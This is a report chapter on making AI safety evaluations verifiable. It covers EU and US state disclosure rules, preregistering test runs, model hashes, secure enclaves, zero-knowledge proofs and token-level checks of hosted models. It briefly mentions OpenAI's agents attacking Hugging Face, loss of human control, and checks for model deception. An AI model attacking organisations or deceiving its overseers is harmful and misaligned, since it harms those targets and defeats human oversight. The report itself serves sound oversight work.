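METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning only because OpenAI chose to show it. The European Union and several US states have begun to require some of this disclosure and access by law. The EU's rules come closest to covering what an outsider needs to repeat a safety test, but most of the information goes to a regulator and isn't made public. The US state laws mostly require summaries.

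### The EU code and its signatories

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act describes these duties broadly, so on 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how companies can meet them. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to assess every covered model for four risks: loss of human control, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

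Companies can decline to sign the code, but they still have to obey the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies have to show it by other means. The Commission's list of signatories names 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The safety chapter applies to fewer companies than signed the code, because many signatories build models too small for it to cover. The chapter's chairs assumed while drafting it that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

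### What a model report must contain

Before putting a covered model on the European market, a signatory must prepare a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The table compares the report's required contents with the conditions for repeating a test.

| What an outsider needs | What the model report must contain | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
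| Model version | A description of the versions on the market or in use, and a comparison of scores across versions | Whether the company must name the exact checkpoint behind each score |
| System prompt | The prompt itself | Whether the tests used the same prompt |
| Settings and harness | How the company ran each test and drew out the model's abilities, and how scores compare across settings | Which settings to list, such as temperature or seed |
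| Scoring rule | How the company scored the test, and how the model compares with people where relevant | Whether the company must fix the rule in advance |
| Runs | "All results" relevant to understanding the risks | Whether the company must state the number of runs |
| Transcripts | At least five random samples from each relevant test | How the company draws the samples |

Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to compare the scores of o1's two checkpoints in a report on the model, if it had tested both. It would also have had to explain why it considered the risks acceptable, what the safety margin was, and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Critics of OpenAI's biology tests of o3 had asked for this kind of explanation.

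The code's phrase "all results" bears most directly on selective disclosure. On a natural reading, a company that runs a test ten times must report all ten results. But the company decides which results are relevant, and it could leave out a run it considers faulty. Some of those decisions would be honest, since testers do find broken test harnesses. An AI Office official who receives one result cannot easily tell whether there were others.

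The code also requires tests to be reproducible, which it defines as giving consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can show this by having a third party successfully replicate its results, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of its data, code and documentation. The glossary lists large samples, measures of statistical significance and repeated runs under different conditions as ways to show that a result is accurate. These are only examples, so a company could rely on other evidence and report a single run.

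Some companies already make part of this public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' disclosures with the code's rules on drawing out a model's abilities. It says at least one developer reported flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in some weapons tests.

The code also requires a company to update its report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its safety justification. Further post-training is one of the listed examples. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update every six months unless nothing relevant has changed. These rules leave room for judgement. Twelve days after releasing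 o1, OpenAI released a newly post-trained version and said that the new version maintained the evaluated capabilities. Under the code, a company that believed this about a new version could release it without a new report.

The AI Office receives the full report, with only the redactions that national security law requires. It normally gets the report by the day of release, but can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends its main justification straight away. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information from it. The regulator may therefore have enough information to repeat a test when an academic researcher does not.

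### What five random transcripts can show

The requirement for random samples prevents companies from submitting only their best-looking transcripts. Suppose a model gives forbidden answers to half of 500 test prompts. A company that picks five transcripts by hand can submit five refusals. If it draws them at random, the chance that all five are refusals is about 3%.

Reading a small sample of transcripts is also a good way to find a broken test. In the earlier illustration based on METR's work with o1, 49 of 100 attempts failed for spurious reasons, such as a badly formatted command. Five transcripts chosen at random would include at least one of these failures about 97% of the time, and a reader could then see that the score underestimated the model's ability.

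Five transcripts are too few to show much about rare failures. If a model gives a forbidden answer 2% of the time, a sample of five has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance of seeing one would require 149 transcripts. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, which would be sensible whenever a safety claim depends on a low failure rate.

Random sampling cannot reveal unreported runs, because the transcripts come from the run that the company reported. In the earlier example, a model breaks a rule on 5% of requests, and its maker runs a 200-prompt test ten times and reports the best run, which has a failure rate of about 2.6%. Five transcripts from that run would show no violation about 88% of the time, compared with 77% for five from an average run, so even an official who suspected selective reporting could not confirm it from the sample. A complete record of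 runs, such as a public register, would address this more directly.

The company also draws the sample itself, so a dishonest one could draw several sets of five transcripts and submit the most flattering. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of all transcripts and choosing the sample by number, although the code does not require this.

### Access for outside evaluators

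The code also requires outside tests before release. Appendix 3.4 lists the resources for a company's own testers, and Appendix 3.5 extends much the same resources to outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the appendices.

- **Access:** as appropriate, the model's internal activity, the probabilities of its outputs, its raw reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.
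- **Information:** as appropriate, the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
- **Time:** enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Support:** enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

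These conditions would prevent several problems in the earlier cases. An evaluator with 20 business days and engineering support has a much better chance of fixing a mismatch between the model and the harness, like the one that hindered the tests of o1. The company also must not store or analyse the prompts and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train later models on the test.

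However, the words "adequate" and "appropriate" in these rules leave companies room for interpretation. A company can argue that a certain test does not require raw reasoning, or that giving access to a helpful-only model would be too dangerous. Under the appendix, companies are to weigh the security risks of deeper access and take protective measures. The model report must describe the access evaluators received, so the AI Office can at least question a restrictive choice.

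The code has two exceptions to the duty to use outside evaluators. One applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while few organisations can test for nuclear or biological risks, but it becomes harder to justify as the number of qualified evaluators grows.

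The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would raise the risk. This avoids unnecessary work on small variants of existing models. But the company runs the quick tests itself, and a weak test harness could make a new model look no more capable than an old one. A reference model that was on the market before July 2025 also need not have gone through the code's full assessment.

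Under a separate rule for research after release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its raw reasoning if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe" exception also applies to this rule. Companies choose the evaluators but must publish the criteria they use to assess applications.

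These evaluators also get protections that most researchers lack. The company may not take legal or technical action against them for their testing or for publishing what they find, provided they follow rules such as not disrupting the service and following the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the company may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. METR's agreement on GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI a much broader right to withhold approval.

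The protections apply only to researchers the company accepts as evaluators, so those it rejects may be no better off. For tests before release, the code lets outsiders control the publication of their findings only as far as confidentiality obligations allow. A strict contract could therefore keep an unfavourable conclusion from the public.

### The Commission's powers to test and fine

In the first year of the EU regime, companies had duties but faced no penalties. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explained that the AI Office could enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market. The powers for new models began on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a company and, if these are not enough to judge compliance, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also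 test a model to investigate a systemic risk, and it can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

The Commission's power to test models itself is a stronger check on selective reporting than any document, because the luck behind a company's best run does not carry over to a new one. In the 200-prompt example, the model would fail a single new run by the Commission about 88% of the time, no matter how many runs the company had made.

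The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. By early October 2026, the Commission had held these powers for two months, and no fine against the maker of a general-purpose model appeared to be public.

How well the AI Office can use its powers depends on its staff. When the code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs who led work on its safety chapter wrote that the office needed many more exceptional technical experts. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and recommended copying the UK AI Security Institute's higher pay and faster hiring. They also warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, leaving too few staff for each one unless the Commission limited the rules to the most advanced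 models.

### US state laws

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later. The audit rule applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

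The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must list the release date, supported languages and intended uses, among other things. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The bill does not require developers to name the checkpoint they tested, describe its settings or disclose how many runs they made.

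Two other provisions could still help outsiders. Large developers must provide the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but a summary that omits the settings would be hard to verify in any format. The bill also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that presented the best of ten runs as typical might break this rule, but it could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

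The auditor must determine whether the developer substantially complied with these requirements, including the one to follow its own published safety framework. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The bill does not require the auditor to rerun any tests, and it does not mention access to a helpful-only model.

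California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no audit requirement. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes them as otherwise very similar to Illinois's SB 315. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists duties shared by all three laws, including a published framework, transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reports. None of the listed duties would require a company to disclose its test settings or all its test runs.

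California has since passed two more laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. The office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI models. The state will set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. AB 1405, which the governor signed at the same time, creates a public registry of AI auditors and, according to CIO Dive, includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

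| Law | Tested version | Settings | All runs | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Not specified in the engrossed bill | Not specified | Not specified; summaries of results only | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | No such duty among those Cooley lists | No such duty listed | No such duty listed | Companies describe any use of outsiders |
| New York RAISE Act | No such duty among those Cooley lists | No such duty listed | No such duty listed | Companies describe any use of outsiders |
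| California SB 813 | Concerns assessors, not companies' reports | Same | Same | Voluntary assessment |
| California AB 1405 | Concerns auditors, not companies' reports | Same | Same | Registry and conduct rules for auditors |

The California laws about auditors could help with replication, because an organisation that must use credible methods to keep its official status has a reason to record model versions, sampling settings and test runs. But a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to hire an auditor.

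### Voluntary reporting standards

Voluntary standards contain much of the detail that these laws lack. STREAM, published in 2025, is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological dangers. Developers who follow it report the model version they tested, the safeguards that were active, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results. A developer that fills in its three-page template gives readers most of what they need to interpret a score, although hazardous test questions may stay secret.

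The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has written a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency when evaluators work with companies. An evaluator can point to such a standard when a company offers only a few days of access and wants a broad right to veto publication. This only works if most evaluators insist on the same conditions, because otherwise the company can hire one that doesn't.

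NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks is also voluntary. It advises anyone who runs these tests to measure the uncertainty of their results, share details of the evaluation and limit their claims to what the evidence supports.

State laws could give these standards some legal force. The engrossed Illinois bill requires a developer to explain how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. If a company wrote that it would follow STREAM and then published a score without the number of runs, an auditor could report this as a failure to comply. The auditor would have little basis for reporting the same omission by a company that had made no such promise.

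### The case for binding rules

The main argument for binding rules is that voluntary disclosure puts honest companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies have identical models, and one reports all ten of its test runs while the other reports only its best one. Customers would conclude that the second company's model is safer. If the law required both companies to report every run, the honest one would no longer be at a disadvantage.

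A regulator can also receive information that a company has good reason to keep from the public, such as test prompts about weapons. Regulators can use the EU's full model reports to check such tests without publishing them. The public then has to trust the regulator's judgement, but the regulator, unlike the company, does not profit from the model's release.

Cost is a serious objection to outside checks. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 in API credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. OpenAI provided the credits for free, so the company under investigation covered a large part of the cost. An independent fund could avoid this dependence, but someone would have to pay for it. Public oversight also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405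 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for the auditor registry, based on an earlier version of the bill.

These sums are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but they could exclude small evaluators and burden small developers. The EU code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports. Cost is also a much stronger objection to new tests than to disclosing the details of tests a company has already run.

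Security is a stronger reason for caution, especially about access to helpful-only models. To reduce the risk of leaks without giving up outside checks, the Illinois bill lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. But an auditor who cannot take notes may struggle to analyse thousands of test results. Supervised access to the full records on the company's computers would be a better compromise.

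Companies may also meet the legal requirements without testing their models thoroughly. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the Illinois audits check companies against their own standards. A company that makes vague promises is therefore more likely to pass its audit. If it promises only to "test models for hacking ability before release" in its framework, one short run with a poor harness could be enough. An auditor can check more if the company promises five runs on the final checkpoint and publication of every result, because each part can be compared with the company's records.

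Legal advice may push companies in that direction. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and recommends that they review the role of legal privilege in the audit process. This is ordinary legal advice, but a company that follows it may make fewer specific promises and keep fewer frank records of failed tests. Lawmakers could limit the problem by writing exact requirements into the law itself, covering the tested version, the settings, the number of runs and all their results. Auditors could then check the same list at every company, whatever its framework promised.

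## Registering runs in advance and proving which model was tested

A regulator who receives one test result from an AI company usually can't tell whether the company ran the test once or ten times. Medical researchers have faced a similar problem and address it mainly through preregistration, which means recording a study's plan before anyone knows the results. A register of such plans shows which results are missing, but not which version of an AI model produced a result. To identify the version, computer scientists have developed methods based on cryptography and secure hardware.

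### Hidden trials and switched outcomes in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives a drug trial's plan before the trial begins, and a company that wants approval for a drug must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA's files can therefore be used to check medical journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, from these files and searched for the matching journal articles.

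| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as positive despite the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals published 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. According to the FDA, only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) did. The drugs' average benefit over a placebo was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

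The "not published" column needs a qualification. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* examined the same 74 trials and found 32 without an article of their own, but 23 of these appeared in articles that combined several trials. Most of the combined articles did not address the original question, whether the drug beat a placebo. An AI company could similarly average a worrying hacking score with several harmless ones.

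Researchers who publish every trial can still mislead readers by choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of heart disease drugs and supplements funded by the US government's heart institute. None of the trials from before 2000 were listed on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov before publication. All of the later ones were, and the researchers had to name their main outcome there.

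Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Unpublished trials probably don't explain the drop, because researchers usually publish trials of this size. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure, so nearly half could have looked successful if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results.

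Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the drop. The sample is small. Ordinary heart care also improved around 2000, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. According to the paper's list of trials, 18 of the 25 later ones had started before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Registration may have stopped researchers from switching outcomes when they wrote up these 18 trials, but it can't have influenced the original designs.

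Reporting of antidepressant trials has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. New registration rules probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity may have helped too. Enforcement of registration and reporting rules has been weak. The US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines under its reporting law, and many journals that officially require registration still published unregistered trials.

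The FDA gives companies a stronger incentive to register their trials. According to *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, companies must preregister every trial they intend to use to get a drug approved, so they can't use a favorable result from an unregistered trial. An AI regulator could likewise accept only registered runs as evidence for a safety claim.

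### What a register of safety evaluations would record

Suppose a company wants to use a test of 200 prompts to show that its model breaks a safety rule on at most 3% of requests. The table shows what it might file.

| Item | Filed before the test | Filed after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An identifier for the exact checkpoint, and whether it is the release version or a helpful-only one | Confirmation that the tester used this checkpoint |
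| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, token limit, system prompt and harness | Any departures from these settings |
| Tasks | The 200 prompts or a sealed copy, and how the tester chose them | The prompts, or the name of someone who may inspect them |
| Scoring rule | The judge, the pass mark, and how to count refusals and cheating | The score under this rule, with any other analysis labelled as unplanned |
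| Runs | Five, each with a different seed | All five results, including aborted runs and the reasons for stopping them |
| Stopping rule | Each run ends after 200 prompts | The point at which each run ended |

The plan should include the scoring rule so that a tester can't choose one afterwards to suit the result, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would have allowed.

A stopping rule matters because a company that can choose when to stop testing can raise its chance of passing without hiding a run. A model that fails on 5% of prompts has a 12.4% chance of passing the full test. If the company may also stop after 50 prompts when the failure rate is at most 3%, the model can pass early with no more than one failure. The chance of that is 28%, more than double the chance of passing the full test.

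*Evaluation Cards*, Singh and colleagues' recommendations for Chatbot Arena and the EU code all contain parts of such a register, but they mostly concern what happens after a test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to preregistration. Under its design, an auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand and the result goes into a public log, but no one has to state the number of runs in advance.

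### Exploration, new checkpoints and secret rehearsals

Registration leaves room for exploration. The 12 heart trials with benefits on other measures still reported them, but not as the main result. AI testers need room to explore because they often don't know what they are looking for until they have spent time with a model. Someone who tries to get dangerous help from it will change her prompts, give it new tools and follow up on odd answers, and a fixed plan would make her work worse. She could explore freely, label what she finds as exploratory, and then register a final test on prompts she hasn't used. If she finds a dangerous ability along the way, the finding counts immediately, because a working attack is convincing without a preregistered plan.

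Companies may also have to write the plan before the checkpoint they will test exists. They could register a rule for choosing it, such as "the checkpoint approved for release", and add its identifier just before the first run. If they later train the model further, they would file a dated amendment and either repeat the test or explain why the old result still applies. This procedure would have prevented two weeks of confusion among readers of o1's system card.

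Secret runs are the hardest problem. A few employees can run a safety evaluation in an afternoon, look at the result and register a plan the next day as if they hadn't yet run the evaluation. A company would struggle to hide a large drug trial, which needs hundreds of patients and many doctors.

The company gains more from secret rehearsals if it controls the randomness. Suppose it runs the 200 prompts with ten different seeds, and only the seventh run passes. If it can register a plan that uses the seventh seed, and its software gives identical answers each time, the official run will also pass. If an outsider instead picks the seed and draws new prompts after the company has filed its plan, the company will have learned from its rehearsals roughly how its model will do, but it won't have improved its odds of passing.

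A company could still try several tests beforehand and register only one that its model does well on. A regulator can limit this by choosing some of the tests itself. Penalties for undisclosed runs would also help, although the uncollected fines in medicine suggest that penalties may not change much if they aren't enforced.

### Committing to a model with a hash

A cryptographic hash is a much better identifier for the model than a name such as "o1-near-final-checkpoint", which the company can attach to any file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code (64 characters for the common function SHA-256). Changing a single weight produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the weights from the code or to make another file with the same code.

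A company can therefore commit itself to a model without revealing it:

1. The company saves the checkpoint, calculates the hash of the weights and publishes it with a date.
2. Before the test, the evaluator calculates the hash of the files on the test computer and checks that it matches.
3. After release, an inspector does the same with the files on the servers that answer customers.

If all three hashes match, the company published, tested and deployed the same weights. It should publish separate hashes for the system prompt, filters and sampling settings.

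Testers can commit to prompts in the same way. A company could register the hash of 200 questions about nerve agents and show the questions only to a regulator, who would know that nobody had replaced the difficult ones later. For short or predictable texts, the company should add a long random string before calculating the hash. Otherwise an outsider could guess the text and confirm the guess by hashing it.

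If the company converts the weights to another file format, their hash changes, even though the model may behave identically. Quantising the weights also changes the hash, and can change the model's behaviour a lot. Mismatched hashes therefore show that two files differ, but not how much the difference matters.

The second and third steps also require someone to inspect the company's files, which an ordinary customer can't do. Most companies would refuse to let a stranger copy the weights to check them. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can connect a score to a hash while keeping the weights secret.

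### Running the test inside secure hardware

Some processors can create an enclave, a sealed part of the computer with encrypted memory. The machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter what happens inside. The chip also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of exactly which software the enclave has loaded. Anyone can check the signature using the manufacturer's public key.

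In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The company and the auditor check the chip's signature. The company then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave decrypts both, calculates their hashes and runs the test. It outputs one overall score and a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions. The statement goes into the public log.

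The enclave hides the weights from the auditor and the questions from the company. This would resolve both developers' fear that their models will be stolen and evaluators' fear that companies will train on their tests. The same method can cover the released product. When the company later loads a model to serve customers, the enclave compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each customer can get a signed statement that the answer came from the model with the published score.

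Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service with Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

| | Enclave | Same type of processor, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
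| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but this figure is for an ordinary processor, with neither setup using an enclave. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics chip at the prices in the table. Most of the extra cost comes from using an ordinary processor, and the enclave about doubles the price. The cost is still small for a safety test. A test with 500 answers of 300 tokens each costs about $9 and takes 23 hours in the enclave, compared with 18 cents and 12 minutes on the graphics chip.

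These figures are for a small model. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips that support enclaves, such as Nvidia's H100, could cut the overhead to about five times. But the largest commercial models need many graphics chips working together, and the researchers say the technology did not yet support enclaves spanning several chips.

A company may have to quantise a model to fit it into an enclave. The enclave can certify that the quantised copy came from the full model, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the company could then deploy the full model and treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation. This is risky for safety claims because quantisation made one copy of CodeLlama far more likely to reveal its secret key, and a certificate of origin doesn't show that the two versions refuse the same requests. Testing the version that customers get would be safer.

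Outsiders also have to trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype is Amazon. Amazon would have a conflict of interest if its own models were under test. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, for example by interfering with the computer's memory. A company could run the test on hardware from several makers so that outsiders can choose which one to trust, but then a flaw in any of the hardware could leak the model's weights.

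Secure enclaves might eventually let evaluators do more than compute a score. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a level of access at which an evaluator can run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it. An evaluator with this access could look inside the model for signs of deception as well as count its refusals. The paper recommends combining secure enclaves with legal agreements and physical safeguards.

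### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. With one, an AI company can convince an outsider that it calculated a model's answer correctly, without revealing the model's secret weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for proving which model produced a set of test results, and it works for many kinds of model. The system translates the model into a large set of equations and creates two keys, a large one for making proofs and a tiny one for checking them. The company runs the test as usual and saves the inputs and outputs. For each output, it produces a proof that weights with the published hash give that output for that input. Anyone with the checking key can verify the proofs and recalculate the score. The company can also combine the proofs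 into one that confirms the overall score while keeping the individual answers private.

Checking is quick, but making a proof is extremely slow.

| Model | Number of weights | Time to make one proof | Time to check it | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network for recognising digits | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 14 MB |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
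| LSTM, an older type of sequence model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a miniature language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

Proving time depends on the number of operations rather than the number of weights, which is why nanoGPT takes longer than the bigger image generator. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes. Proving 500 answers of 300 tokens each with nanoGPT would take about 13 years on one machine, although many machines could share the work. Llama 3.1 8B has about 32,000 times as many weights as nanoGPT. South and colleagues accept that these limits rule out the largest commercial models for now.

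Later systems can handle far larger models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 system by Bing-Jyue Chen and colleagues that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. That is slightly less time than South and colleagues needed for nanoGPT, even though Llama 2 7B is 28,000 times larger, but the two teams may have used very different computers. *DiFR* also cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B, plus 986 seconds for the cryptographic commitments. Despite this progress, a full safety evaluation is still impractical at 44 minutes per token.

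South and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to use such proofs once a model is on sale. The company answers customers at normal speed, saves the data for each answer and makes a proof only when someone challenges that answer. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, a customer who challenged 30 answers at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one that the company couldn't prove. The rules should settle in advance whether the customer or the company pays for the proofs.

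The proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions and on a setup file generated from secret numbers. The file's creators must have destroyed those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. These assumptions are easier to accept than a company's word. A proof covers a slightly rounded version of the model, so outputs may differ slightly from normal use. For a large model, an enclave is currently much more practical.

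### Checking hosted answers with a trusted copy

Someone who has a trusted copy of the model can check a provider's answers with much less work. Repeating a request and comparing the texts is unreliable, because rounding differences can change the wording even at temperature zero. The statistical tests described earlier avoid this problem by comparing many samples of answers. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, instead checks the provider's choice of each token.

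Many programs for running language models choose the next token by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, and the temperature scales them. In the earlier example, the scores were 2 for "Sorry", 1 for "Sure" and 0 for "Here". Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives the random numbers 0.3, 1.6 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3, 2.6 and 0.5, so the answer should begin with "Sure".

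The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer into her trusted copy and calculates these totals for every position with the same seed. If the provider's token has the highest total, it gets a score of zero. Otherwise its score is the gap to the highest total, which would be 0.3 if the answer began with "Sorry" and 2.1 if it began with "Here". She averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from computers she knows are running the model as claimed. Rounding should matter only when two totals are nearly tied. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

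When comparing a 300-token batch from a 4-bit quantised model with one from the original, the method gives the quantised batch the worse score more than 99.9% of the time. It also detected wrong seeds and simulated software faults. Small changes are harder to find when the computers running the declared setup use different types of chip. With Qwen3-30B, for instance, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was difficult to distinguish from ordinary variation between two chips.

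A related method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations with each answer, and the verifier compares it with her own. But the record shows only that the model processed the text. A dishonest provider could produce an answer another way, run it through the correct model and send a record that matches the verifier's. Token-DiFR is better suited to safety tests because it also checks how the provider chose the words.

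Anyone can use Token-DiFR today on an open-weight model by requesting answers at temperature zero, where the seed doesn't matter. Such checks are needed in practice. When Moonshot AI compared companies hosting its open-weight model Kimi K2, some matched the reference version's pattern of tool use by only 61% to 72%. With a closed model, a regulator or auditor would need access to the weights, the seeds and any hidden reasoning, because each token depends on all the tokens before it.

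### Ten valid proofs, one published result

Suppose a company publishes the hash of its model and runs the 200-prompt test ten times, with new seeds and prompts each time. The model breaks the rule on 10, 8, 12, 9, 13, 6, 11, 10, 14 and 7 prompts, for a total of 100 failures in 2,000 answers, or 5%. A run passes if the failure rate is at most 3%, so only the sixth run passes. The company makes a valid proof for each run, publishes the sixth and deletes the other nine.

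A sceptical outsider checks the published proof and confirms that the hash matches the company's commitment, the program calculated the score correctly, and the released model has the same hash. She can be certain that this model scored 3.0% on this test, but she cannot discover that it failed the other nine times, because each proof covers only one run. The proof may make matters worse, since readers could mistake certainty about the score for certainty about the model's safety.

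A complete register of runs would expose selective reporting. The enclave's software could block each test from starting until it had added a numbered entry to the public log, with the hashes of the model and the plan. If the company ran the test ten times, readers would see ten entries, and if it cut the power during a bad run, they would see an entry without a result. Schnabl and colleagues' log could be extended to do this. The company could still do practice runs outside the enclave, but if the auditor kept the prompts secret and chose the seeds, a lucky practice run would not help it pass.

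An evaluator who controls the runs can achieve much the same with less technology. She decides how many runs to make, keeps every result and publishes their average of 5%. Registering her plan would still be worthwhile, because evaluators can select results too. She also still needs proof of which model she tested. If the company gave her a more cautious variant than the one it sells, she could report all ten runs accurately and her 5% would still describe a model that no customer uses.

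## Evaluators working inside the companies

An outside evaluator usually has to trust the company about which model it provided. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies, where they can examine saved models and records of earlier tests for themselves. These embedded evaluators are meant to have access close to an employee's. The two companies have carried out this idea quite differently.

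### Problems that start before the final checkpoint

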